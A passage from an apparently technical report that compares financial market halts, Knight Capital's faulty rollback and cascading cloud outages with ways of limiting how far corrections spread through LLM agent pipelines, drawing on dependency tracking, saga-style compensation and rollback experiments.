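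At the June 2010 meeting, Eric Noll of Nasdaq warned that halts in single shares could lead to incorrect prices for the indices that included them. Donohue wanted the companies that calculate indices to prepare for this.

Suppose an ETF holds ten stocks in equal amounts, each priced at $100 the evening before. In the morning, seven trade at $95 and the other three haven't traded yet because of halts or late openings. At the last known prices, the holdings average $96.50, but if the three would really trade at $80, the average is $90.50. A market maker can't tell which figure is closer and can't trade the three stocks to hedge its risk, so it might offer only $85 for a share of the fund. If someone has to sell at once, the fund trades well below the value of its holdings, and the sudden drop can trigger a halt in the fund as well.

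US shares opened sharply lower on August 24, 2015, amid fears about China's economy. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that an SEC staff research note found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the morning's turmoil worse. The article reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, a category that is mostly ETFs. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate of more than 1,000 ETF halts, about 85% of the day's total, so the 1,278 probably includes halts in ordinary shares. Even so, trading in each affected fund stopped about three times on average. For many of them, one pause was evidently not enough to establish a stable price. SEC chair Mary Jo White said that some products had also traded far below the value of their holdings.

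The figures are consistent with the explanation in the ten-share example, but they do not establish how much of the mispricing it accounts for. If about 85% of the halts were in the funds themselves, halts in the shares they held can explain only part of the mispricing. Late openings in those shares could also leave a market maker without prices, just as halts could. A halt in a fund could prolong the mispricing, because arbitrageurs cannot buy an underpriced fund while trading in it is halted. But the halts did not cause the initial wave of selling, and because a fund usually had to fall sharply before the rule halted it, some of the mispricing must have come before the halts.

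### Knight Capital's rollback

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault on August 1, 2012. One attempt to fix the fault made it worse. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

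Knight used a program called SMARS to split large customer orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, had used a counter to stop sending small orders once they had filled the large one. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the large one was filled.

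In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. Orders for this program carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had previously switched on Power Peg. The new code gave the flag a new meaning, and Knight intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the installation. On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending small orders.

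Knight's engineers could see that something was wrong but not where. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and those servers still held Power Peg, so they began running it too, as the eighth server already was. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%.

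The SEC's order does not divide the $460 million loss between the original fault and the failed repair, so it would be wrong to blame all of it on the rollback. The rollback was also a mistaken correction, because the engineers removed code that was working. Still, going back to the previous version is a standard response when a new one seems to have caused trouble. It failed here because the engineers restored the old program while its inputs kept their new meaning, which could also happen in a rollback that removes the right code.

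The same could happen to the forecaster and the purchaser. Suppose both agents count in dozens until a company updates them to count in single units. Something goes wrong, and engineers restore only the old purchaser. The forecaster then sends 1,000, meaning units, but the purchaser reads it as 1,000 dozen and orders 12,000.

Knight's losses are also an argument for halts. The company had no procedure for stopping SMARS when it behaved strangely, and left it connected to the market while engineers searched for the cause. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, even if nobody knew which server was at fault. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

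### When traders see a halt coming

The prospect of a halt can also do harm. At the start of January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that stops all share trading after a large fall or rise. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell through both limits. It did so again on January 7, after only about 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

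Both times, the second limit was hit within minutes of trading resuming. One explanation is that investors expected the market to close and rushed to sell first. The two limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to expect a second. The rule may have sped up the selling, but we can't know how the first week of January 2016 would have gone without it. The rule was not the only cause, because Chinese shares kept falling that month after regulators had removed it.

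Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing analysed this kind of rush mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy extra shares from pessimistic ones. The borrowing is safe only while they can sell quickly if prices fall. A halt would prevent that, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before it begins. The pessimists will buy those shares only at a price that matches their own lower valuation, so the price when the halt begins is lower than it would be in a market that stayed open. Because investors can foresee this, prices become more volatile as they near the limit that triggers a halt, and so are more likely to reach it, which economists call the magnet effect.

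In the model, the halt doesn't correct anyone's mistake, and investors trade sensibly throughout. The model therefore describes how a known rule for intervening changes behaviour, but it can't establish how strong the effect is in a real market. US experience suggests that the effect can be weak. Share trading in the US was halted market-wide on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7%. The index did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other firms reviewed the halts in 2021, concluded that they had worked as intended, and found little sign of a magnet effect. The wider gap between the US limits may be part of the reason, though the two markets also differ in many other ways.

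The length of a halt involves a similar trade-off. At the 2010 meeting, Chuck Vice of the Intercontinental Exchange argued for very short halts, because 30 minutes without prices would expose clearinghouses, the firms that guarantee trades, to large risks. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee doubted that five seconds would be enough after a fall caused by real news, when people as well as programs would need time to react. It suggested adding a second, longer pause to be used if the first failed to attract buyers.

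### What carries over to AI pipelines

Knight Capital is the closest of these cases to an AI pipeline because its servers and order systems belonged to one company and were supposed to work together rather than compete. Reverting an LLM agent to an older prompt or model can make it misread its inputs in the same way if the agents upstream have since changed their output format.

The problem with cancelled trades can also arise without competition. Suppose the purchaser orders 1,200 units from a supplier and a sales agent promises all 1,200 to a customer. If a checker cancels only the order, the company owes the customer goods it doesn't have. Fixing this takes both a corrected number and compensation, such as a new agreement with the customer.

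Traders' reactions to an expected halt carry over less well to pipelines. Traders rush to sell, or stop buying, to protect their own money at others' expense. A purchaser and a budgeter that share a task have no such reason to act before a checker steps in. They might have one if their developers rewarded each agent separately, for example for finishing its own step on time, or if the agents belonged to different companies. Agents that buy and sell for rival owners would be much more like the traders of 2010 than like agents in a pipeline.

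The five-second halt may have helped the futures market because new buyers could arrive from outside. Pausing a pipeline brings in no new information by itself, so the purchaser will still order 1,200 units afterwards unless somebody fixes the forecast during the pause. But a company that runs its own pipeline can stop every agent at once, so the halt does not push the trouble from one part to another. US exchanges could not easily stop all trading at once in 2010. The company would still have to restart the agents carefully, because work that piled up during the halt can overload them, as has happened in cloud services.

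## Cloud outages in which the repair caused further failures

Most large online services consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. A shop's checkout program might call one service for the price, another to charge the card and a third to reserve the stock. Each service queues incoming calls and works through them. If a caller gets no answer within a set time (the timeout), it usually sends the call again (a retry).

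Queues and retries hide small faults because a call that fails once usually succeeds a moment later. After a longer interruption, the whole backlog can arrive at once when the fault is repaired, overloading the services that handle it.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes metastable failures, in which an overload keeps itself going after its original cause has gone. That cause might be a power cut, a bad update or a burst of traffic. Retries usually sustain the overload.

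Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and users send it 80. A caller that gets no answer within one second retries, up to twice. The service handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect which callers have given up.

If the service pauses for half a second, 40 requests pile up. It resumes before anyone has waited long enough to retry. It can handle 20 more requests a second than it receives, so it clears the queue in two seconds.

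Suppose the service pauses for five seconds. After the first two seconds, 240 requests arrive every second: 80 new ones, 80 first retries and 80 second retries. By the time engineers restore the service, 960 requests are waiting. A request that arrives then waits 9.6 seconds, but its caller gives up after one. The service now works at full speed, but every answer comes too late, so every caller uses both retries. Demand stays at 240 requests a second, and the queue keeps growing.

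Doubling the service's capacity to 200 would not end this overload. Emptying the queue once would not end it either, because the callers whose requests vanished would retry within a second and a new queue would form. Engineers have to cut the number of new requests until the service could keep up even if every caller used every retry. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for this limit. When retries are the only thing adding to the load, it is

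safe load = capacity / largest possible number of attempts per request

In the example, the safe load is 100 / 3, or about 33 new requests a second. Below that, the service always recovers once the trigger is gone. At 80 requests a second, it normally runs well, but a long enough pause can bring it down. Operators accept this risk because staying below the safe load would leave two thirds of their capacity idle.

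Huang, Magnusson and colleagues reproduced the effect with MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. Callers waited three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers cut most of the main server's processing power for a few seconds, then restored it.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
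| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the second row, callers were eventually making about 20,000 attempts a second, of which about 600 succeeded. The server had all its processing power back, but the database had still not recovered when the run ended at 500 seconds. A repair one second earlier prevented this. The paper describes one run for each setting, so the exact boundary may be partly due to chance.

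The researchers also searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 failures that fitted the pattern, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. At least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable. Because the researchers looked for this pattern, and some reports were vague, their count shows that it recurs in severe outages but not how often a repair triggers it. Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, called the work of Bronson and colleagues important but pointed out that people in control engineering, healthcare and operations research already knew such problems well.

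### AWS, October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the Domain Name System (DNS), which programs use to look up a service's network addresses.

One AWS program regularly wrote new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of a second program installed them. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its list was newer than the current one. That night, one copy ran unusually slowly while another installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, whose check was by then out of date, replaced the new list with its old one. The other copy then deleted that list because it was old. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and the automation unable to install any.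 Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

This repair set off a failure in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program uses DynamoDB to renew its lease on each physical machine every few minutes. Many leases had expired during the outage. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. Once DynamoDB was reachable, the program tried to re-establish leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and the program queued further attempts. The engineers had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying other steps, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines running the program, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every physical machine had a lease again.

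New servers could now start, but the program that sends them their network settings had a backlog too, so some started without a working connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began using these servers too early. Health checks on the load balancers alternated between failing and passing, so the system kept removing equipment from service and putting it back, even when it was healthy. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered automatic failovers (switches to equipment elsewhere) that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failovers, and the healthy equipment returned to service. EC2 returned to normal at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS repair.

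EC2 could not have started new servers reliably while the database was unreachable, so the manager's collapse delayed the benefit of the repair rather than adding a new harm. The load balancers are a clearer case of new harm. AWS dates their errors from 5:30 a.m., two minutes after EC2 began starting servers again, and lists none during the original outage. Their failing health checks then disrupted services that had already recovered. For example, the service that issues temporary security credentials had been working again since 1:19 a.m. but had errors from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. Leaving the database unreachable would still have been worse than these later failures.

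### Google Cloud, June 2025

Four months earlier, Google Cloud had a similar problem when it restarted a repaired service. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report. Google's Service Control program checks that each incoming request has permission and is within the customer's quota. In May, Google added code to it that crashed on blank fields. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

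Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had used a built-in switch to turn off the faulty check everywhere, and smaller regions began to recover. In some larger regions, including us-central1 in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not programmed the copies to wait a random interval before retrying. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

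Google (2025) reports that every other region had recovered by 12:48 p.m. Pacific time and us-central1 by 1:49 p.m. The regions had the same fault and received the same fix, so the extra hour is a rough measure of how much the rush of restarts delayed recovery. However, us-central1 is also one of Google's larger regions and might have taken longer anyway.

### Similar incidents in 2026

Microsoft's Azure cloud had the clearest case of a valid repair that broke something else. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the incident began on February 2 with a mistaken correction. An automated security job closed public access to storage accounts that should not have been public, but because of faulty data it also closed some that Microsoft had left open on purpose. Virtual machines download small setup programs from those accounts, so customers in many regions could no longer reliably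 create or expand groups of machines.

Engineers confirmed on a test instance that restoring access worked, then restored it region by region. The test could not show what would happen when all the blocked work resumed at once. At 12:07 a.m. UTC on February 3, they reopened several heavily used accounts in the East US region. One minute later, a separate service called managed identities, which gives programs the credentials they need to use other services, began to fail. The resumed work sent it a flood of requests, and automatic retries multiplied them. Azure's routing then redirected retries to West US, where the service also became overloaded.

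Microsoft added capacity twice, and both times the retries overwhelmed it. At 3:55 a.m. engineers began removing all traffic from the service to repair it, and they let traffic back in gradually from 4:25. Everything was normal by 6:05, about six hours after the second failure began.

Microsoft's account does not suggest that managed identities used anything from the storage accounts. The work that had been waiting for storage needed both storage and managed identities. A graph of which service uses which output would therefore not have placed managed identities downstream of the correction, and a search of the blast radius, as defined for outputs, would have missed them. A search for harm caused by load must also cover the services that the affected work will call when it resumes.

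Restoring power can cause a similar rush. After a power failure at an Azure datacentre on February 7, so many machines needed repair at once that they strained the systems coordinating the repairs. Engineers sped up the recovery by postponing less important repairs, according to the final review in Microsoft's *Azure status history*. This surge, however, mainly slowed the recovery and did not spread to another region.

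Google (2026) reports that one of the London region's three zones, which are meant to fail independently, lost power on October 20. In response, automatic systems and customers' own programs moved work to the other two zones and filled them up, so customers there also saw delays and errors.

Many repairs cause no further failures. On February 27, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini models, and customers' requests began to fail. Engineers reversed the change and added capacity, and Google reports full recovery within two hours, with no second failure. The other incidents in this section were included because a repair or failover caused trouble, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

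### How often fixes are wrong

Apart from the security job, the corrections in these outages addressed real faults. Engineers also make wrong repairs, as those at Knight Capital did. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) studied four large operating systems and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes to released software were incorrect and affected users. The share was 39% for fixes to concurrency bugs, which, like the fault in AWS's address lists, depend on the timing of several processes.

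An incorrect fix may leave part of the problem in place without causing new failures. In *An Empirical Study of Supplementary Bug Fixes*, Park and colleagues (2012) found that 22% to 33% of resolved bugs in three open-source projects had taken more than one attempt to fix. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) found that 7% of security fixes left part of the vulnerability open and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way.

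Only the last figure comes close to a rate of side effects, and it counts bad fixes, not good ones that disturbed other programs. All three studies cover permanent changes to code, mostly written by people with more time than an engineer has during an outage. They are a reason to check fixes carefully, but they can't be used to estimate how often correcting an agent's output does harm.

### Ways to limit the load, and what they cost

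A caller whose request fails can wait one second before retrying, then two, then four, with some randomness so that callers don't all retry at the same time. Google promised after its 2025 outage to check that its systems do this. The drawback is that some callers wait longer than they need to after the service has recovered.

Spacing out retries also only delays them. If every request in the earlier example still leads to three attempts, a long overload eventually brings demand back to 240 a second. Limiting the number of retries lowers the total. If callers may retry only 10% of their requests, demand can't exceed 88 a second, which the service can handle. But then most requests that fail during a brief fault aren't retried.

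In another experiment by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, raising the timeout from one second to two made a web application less prone to metastable failure, but callers took longer to notice requests that had really failed.

Engineers can restart a service gradually by turning away some requests and readmitting traffic in steps, as they did at AWS and Azure. This deliberately prolongs the outage for some users. At AWS, customers were still running into limits on new servers hours after the manager had recovered. In London, Google had power back in the data halls at 8:20 a.m. but didn't begin readmitting traffic until 11:45, after checking its storage systems. Limits can also affect the wrong users. In London, Google's data-analysis service applied a limit too broadly, which caused errors for about 1% of requests from some customers outside the failed zone.

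It is hard to know how much traffic to turn away. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes working this out in advance with mathematical models of queues, simulations and small imitations of the real service. The paper demonstrates the method on a simple example, but a large cloud service would be much harder to model.

A software circuit breaker stops a caller from contacting a service that keeps failing. For example, it might block all calls for 30 seconds after half of the last 20 have failed, then allow one test call and resume normal calls if it succeeds. In the earlier example, a 30-second pause would give the service more than enough time to clear its 960 waiting requests.

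While the breaker blocks calls, the caller has to manage without the service, and some of the blocked calls would have succeeded. If many breakers start allowing calls again at the same moment, they create a new rush. A breaker can also block a working service if it wrongly detects a failure. AWS's health checks were not circuit breakers, but they made a similar error when they took healthy equipment out of service. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when such checks fail.

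**Cells.** An operator can divide a service into separate copies, called cells, each with its own machines and share of the customers. If one of ten equal cells becomes overloaded, about nine tenths of the customers should notice nothing.

The drawback is that cells can't share spare capacity. Suppose each cell can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If one customer suddenly sends 100 more, its cell would receive 180 and fail. A single service with the capacity of ten such cells would go from 800 to 900, still below its limit of 1,000. Letting an overloaded cell send its excess to the others can spread the overload, as happened when Azure redirected retries to West US.

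Cells also have to be separate in practice. In 2025, Google had released its faulty code region by region, but the database sent the policy that triggered the fault to every region within seconds. In London, one Google service was supposed to keep three copies of its data in three zones. A scheduling mistake had put two of them in the zone that lost power, so the service failed when it should have survived.

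### Harm through load and harm through content

An agent pipeline can have the same load problems if one correction causes many reruns. Suppose a company runs the forecasting pipeline for 500 products, and a checker corrects an exchange rate that all of them use. Redoing the order, the budget and the report for each product takes 1,500 LLM calls. The company's LLM provider allows 100 calls a minute, and everyday work uses 80. If all the reruns start at once, the provider will refuse most of the calls, including some for everyday work, and the agents will retry. If the reruns use only the 20 spare calls a minute, they take 75 minutes and everyday work continues.

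During those 75 minutes, however, some budgets use the new exchange rate and others the old one. A report that adds them up will be wrong, even though every agent is working properly. Slowing the reruns protects the provider's service but leaves stale work in place for longer. The company could delay the report until all the budgets use the new rate.

The two kinds of harm differ in whether unlimited capacity in every service would prevent them. It would prevent the overload of Azure's managed identities. The $12,000 budget would still be stale, and the purchaser would still cut a corrected forecast by one sixth. AWS's original DNS fault would probably still have occurred too, because it came from a program acting on an outdated check.

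Remedies for load mostly rely on signs such as errors, delays and long queues, and wrong content may produce none of these. In October 2025, AWS's customer support site had a safeguard that was supposed to bypass a system supplying account information if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid information, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers. Similarly, a circuit breaker would not stop a purchaser that promptly orders 833 units when the company needs 1,000.

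When a system is overloaded, retries can also cause errors in content. For example, a purchaser may send a duplicate order because a slow supplier's confirmation has not yet arrived.

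## Tests of ways to limit how far a correction reaches

Rerunning only the part of a pipeline that a correction affects puts less load on the system and preserves good work, but somebody has to know which earlier results are still valid. When a correction lowers the forecast from 1,200 to 1,000, the budgeter has to redo the budget, but the list of approved suppliers can stay as it is.

### Recording the reasons for each result

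The truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979 limits how far a correction reaches by storing each conclusion with the facts and assumptions that justify it. When someone withdraws an assumption, the system withdraws every conclusion left without a valid justification, including those that rested on other withdrawn conclusions. Suppose a company orders 1,200 units because of a forecast and plans to rent extra storage for two independent reasons, the forecast and a large delivery of another product. If the forecast falls to 1,000, the system withdraws the order but keeps the storage plan, because the delivery still justifies it.

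*Keep Your Receipts* (2026), a paper about cleaning up knowledge that agents have gathered, credits this line of work with settling how to spread withdrawals when the recorded justifications are correct. Even when they are correct, finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Build systems, the programs that turn source code into a finished application, keep similar records. When a file changes, the build system rebuilds whatever used it. Many build systems also compare each rebuilt file with the old version and, if the two are identical, don't rebuild the files that depend on it. Suppose a checker corrects the forecast from 1,200 to 1,190, and the purchaser orders in boxes of 100. The order is still 12 boxes, so the budgeter doesn't need to redo anything, and only the sentence in the report that quotes the forecast needs to change.

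This works less well with LLM agents. As *MemShift* (2026) points out, build systems benefit from it because the same inputs always produce the same rebuilt file. An LLM that redoes the order may word it differently even when the quantity is the same, and a simple comparison would then make every later agent rerun unnecessarily. Comparing only the quantity and the price would avoid these reruns.

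Records of dependencies are also often missing, because an agent's log usually shows what the agent did but not which inputs it relied on. *GRADE* therefore labels each dependency by how it was identified. The log may show the agent reading a file, developers may have added extra logging, or an analyst may assume that each step relied on everything before it. Even a logged access shows only that two steps touched the same data. One set of customer-service logs didn't show which lookup each database change had relied on, so *GRADE* linked each change to every earlier lookup.

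Developers can also ask the agent what evidence it relied on. *Keep Your Receipts* describes testing the answer by removing that evidence and rerunning the agent to see whether it still reaches the same conclusion.

Plans can miss dependencies too. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, argue that systems which split a task into subtasks often wrongly treat some of them as independent. Their system, SeqCV, runs the subtasks one at a time and gives each one all the verified results so far. It accepts a short stretch of output only if several different models support it, and otherwise discards it and splits the subtask further. This raised accuracy by up to 30% over existing systems. Like checks at each handoff, SeqCV catches mistakes before other agents build on them. It does not help a company that finds the mistake later, and it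 can miss mistakes that the different models share.

### Rerunning only what changed

Retinraj's tests with revised facts also show how much selective reruns save. The full experiment covered 120 workflows, each with four successive changes, and compared redoing every decision with selective reruns. These reruns used either a graph that a model built from the agent's reading log or a complete graph from the researcher. The table gives results for two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

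| | Correct plans, Luna | Correct plans, Sol | Decisions redone per change | Cost compared with redoing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo everything | 99.4% | 100.0% | 14.7 | – |
| Graph from the agent's log | 87.6% | 73.3% | 5.4–5.8 | 3% lower (Luna), 10% lower (Sol) |
| Complete graph | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.1 | 42% lower (Luna), 44% lower (Sol) |

The graph from the log saved little because building it cost money. The complete graph was free in this experiment, but a company would have to pay someone to make it.

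Retinraj traces many of the errors to options the agent never looked at. An agent that finds supplier A suitable may not read about suppliers B and C, so its log contains no link to them. If A later becomes unsuitable, the graph doesn't show where to find a replacement. Giving the graph-building model a list of all the records, without their contents, solved this for Sol, which then got every plan right on 60 new workflows. Luna got only 84.8% right, and neither model saved more than about 4%.

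Extra links did much less damage than missing ones. When Retinraj added false links, accuracy hardly changed, but the models redid about 9 decisions per change instead of 5 or 6. It is therefore safer to record a link when it's unclear whether one result relied on another.

LLMs are poor at following such links. *NAQD Env* (2026) tested whether three models could withdraw only the work that a problem had undermined, with the dependencies stated explicitly. The models withdrew at most 6% of what they should have, and only one of 3,150 attempts was fully correct. An ordinary program can follow recorded links without error, so it makes sense to have a program choose which steps to redo and the LLM redo them.

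Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, tried this division of labour on a policy memo about remote healthcare. In one task, the new information was about staff recruitment and had no bearing on the memo. The program left the memo untouched in all three runs. An LLM that updated the memo from the current sources rewrote it every time, and in two of three runs it added irrelevant material about recruitment. When the LLM was also told exactly what had changed, it added such material in all three runs.

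In another task, the researchers edited the criteria for the memo's recommendation. Every method got the new criteria into the final memo, but only the program also kept the intermediate documents consistent with it. Anyone who read only the memo would have missed the difference. The program took 74 seconds, about twice as long as the plain LLM update. The test is tiny, and only the program had the dependency graph.

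Rosen and Rosen's scheme also lacks the rule many build systems use to stop rerunning later steps when a step's output hasn't changed. The scheme identifies each result partly by the identity of the steps before it, so if the forecaster reruns on new data and produces the same forecast, the program still reruns every later agent.

### Actions that an agent can and cannot undo

Dependency records show which results are out of date, but by then agents may have acted on those results outside the pipeline. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them:

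- Some actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading sales records. They need no reversal.
- Some are reversible, such as saving a draft order, because deleting the draft restores the earlier state exactly.
- Some are only compensable, such as sending the order to a supplier. The company can ask the supplier to take 200 units off, but it can't make the first order never have happened.
- Some are irreversible, such as a settled payment or the deletion of data without a backup.

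The idea of compensation comes from databases. A long transaction blocks other users from the data until it finishes, so in 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed breaking it into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes and comes with a compensating transaction. If the fourth step fails, the database runs the compensating transactions for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

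Zhai and colleagues use these classes to decide how far back an agent should go when its instructions change midway. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, then continues from the point just before that action.

The best point to return to is the latest one that comes before every conflict. A later point would leave a conflicting action in place, while an earlier one would discard more work and might require more compensation.

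This relies on three assumptions. Two are that going further back never reduces the cost of compensation and never reduces the amount of discarded work. The compensation assumption can fail. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel as a package, and only the hotel has to change. If the seller charges $200 to cancel the hotel alone but nothing to cancel the whole package, going further back is cheaper.

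The third assumption is that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new instructions. In a pipeline this can leave stale work behind. Suppose the agents take these steps before someone corrects the forecast to 1,000:

1. Save a forecast of 1,200 units.
2. Save a budget of $12,000.
3. Email invitations to a planning meeting.
4. Send the supplier an order for 1,200 units.
5. Save a draft report.

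The rule checks only steps 3 and 4. The invitations are still fine, so the earliest conflict is the order. The agents delete the draft report, ask the supplier to reduce the order, and continue from just after step 3. The old budget remains because the rule didn't check it, since saving it was reversible. Zhai and colleagues expect the LLM to redo such work when it plans its next steps. An agent working alone may do so, since it has access to the whole record, but in a pipeline the budgeter has already finished and may never return to the budget.

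The rule also discards work based on when it was produced, even if it doesn't depend on the corrected step. The agents would have deleted step 5 even if it had been a report on an unrelated product. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a system for research agents that records which claims, plans and drafts depend on a decision. If new evidence undermines the decision, the system rolls back the work that depends on it. The system also tries to predict how hard a decision will be to reverse before the agent makes it.

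### Rollback against a full restart

Zhai and colleagues tested their rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Each job takes 12 to 15 steps, and the user changes the request partway through. For example, the user may ask for an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a second LLM rated the result from 1 to 5. The table shows averages over 144 runs per method. Tokens are the short pieces of text that LLMs read and write, and their number indicates the amount of computation.

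| Response to the changed request | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carry on with the new request, no rollback | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

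Rollback came close to the quality of a full restart, and the difference could be due to chance. It discarded far fewer actions but used 17% more tokens.

The small number of discarded actions mostly results from the test's design. The user's change always arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action. The earliest conflict was therefore also the latest step, and the rule rarely had to go back more than one step. In simulations without a real LLM, rollback discarded about 2.1 actions when the change arrived very late, compared with 7.7 for a restart. With a change that late, the choice of method made little difference to quality, because the agent had already taken all the steps that were hard to reverse.

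The evidence that rollback beats carrying on is also weaker than it appears in the table. Zhai and colleagues give separate results for four mixes of tools, from fully reversible to mostly not, and rollback scored higher than carrying on with only one of them. Carrying on scored between 2.78 and 3.70 across the mixes, so its reported overall average of 2.78 seems too low. With fully reversible tools, rollback and carrying on both scored 3.70 and a restart scored 3.93. The restart may have scored higher because the rollback rule has nothing to roll back in that case and leaves any stale drafts in place, but the gap may also be noise.

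The benefit of rollback also depended on the type of change. When the user only added a request, carrying on did as well as rollback (3.63 against 3.60). When the user imposed a new limit, such as a maximum budget, carrying on scored 1.92 and rollback 2.72. An agent has to be good at replanning to benefit from a rollback. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the change (2.08) and lower than a restart (2.48).

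All the tools were simulated, and every change was a new request from the user rather than a correction of an error. A changed request makes earlier work out of date in much the same way as a corrected fact, so undoing that work should take similar effort. But users have the final say on what they want, while a checker that corrects a forecast can be wrong.

### Correcting the record but not the world

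Rolling back an agent involves changing both its record of events and the outside world. Changing only the record can do harm even if the new content is right. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, showed this with 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. They restored each run with the wrong value still in the plan, let a different model (GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5) take over, and measured how many of the next few entries it got right.

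The share of correct entries was 51% with a note that contained no useful information and 66% with a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. In other runs, the share fell from 50% when the mistake was left in the record to 44% when the researchers rewrote the record to show the earlier agent entering the correct value. Both edits gave the model the same correct value, but the rewritten record implied that the plan was already fixed.

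Falsehood may not be the only reason for the difference. The note came as a message from the user, while the rewritten entry looked like the agent's own work and appeared earlier in the record. Most runs also reached their 24-step limit, so some models may have run out of steps before fixing the plan.

A second experiment varied the actual outcome of an agent's action as well as the report of it. After an agent changed a database in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps mentioned earlier, the researchers either kept the change or removed it, and separately told the next model that the change had succeeded or failed. When the change had been removed, a false report of success lowered the success rate on the whole task from 45% to 28%. When it had been kept, a true report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

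After the forecast drops to 1,000, someone could change the purchaser's record of the 1,200-unit order to show 1,000, but the supplier would still send 1,200. It would be safer to record that the company ordered 1,200, that the right quantity is 1,000, and that the supplier has not yet agreed to the change.

### Keeping results that still pass their checks

Undoing all work from a certain point onward discards good results along with bad ones. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead keeps every result that still meets the task's requirements. The system first works out what each step should produce, which later steps need that result, and what conditions the result must meet, then checks results as they arrive. If a step fails even though it had everything it needed, Dittany repairs or repeats only that step. If something was missing, it adds new steps or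 changes the remaining plan.

In one example, a user wants a week-long trip for five people to three cities on a budget of $3,000. One agent picks the cities, another finds places to stay and transport, and a third combines their results. The third agent chooses $2,880 of accommodation and $720 of transport. Each choice is valid by itself, but together they cost $3,600.

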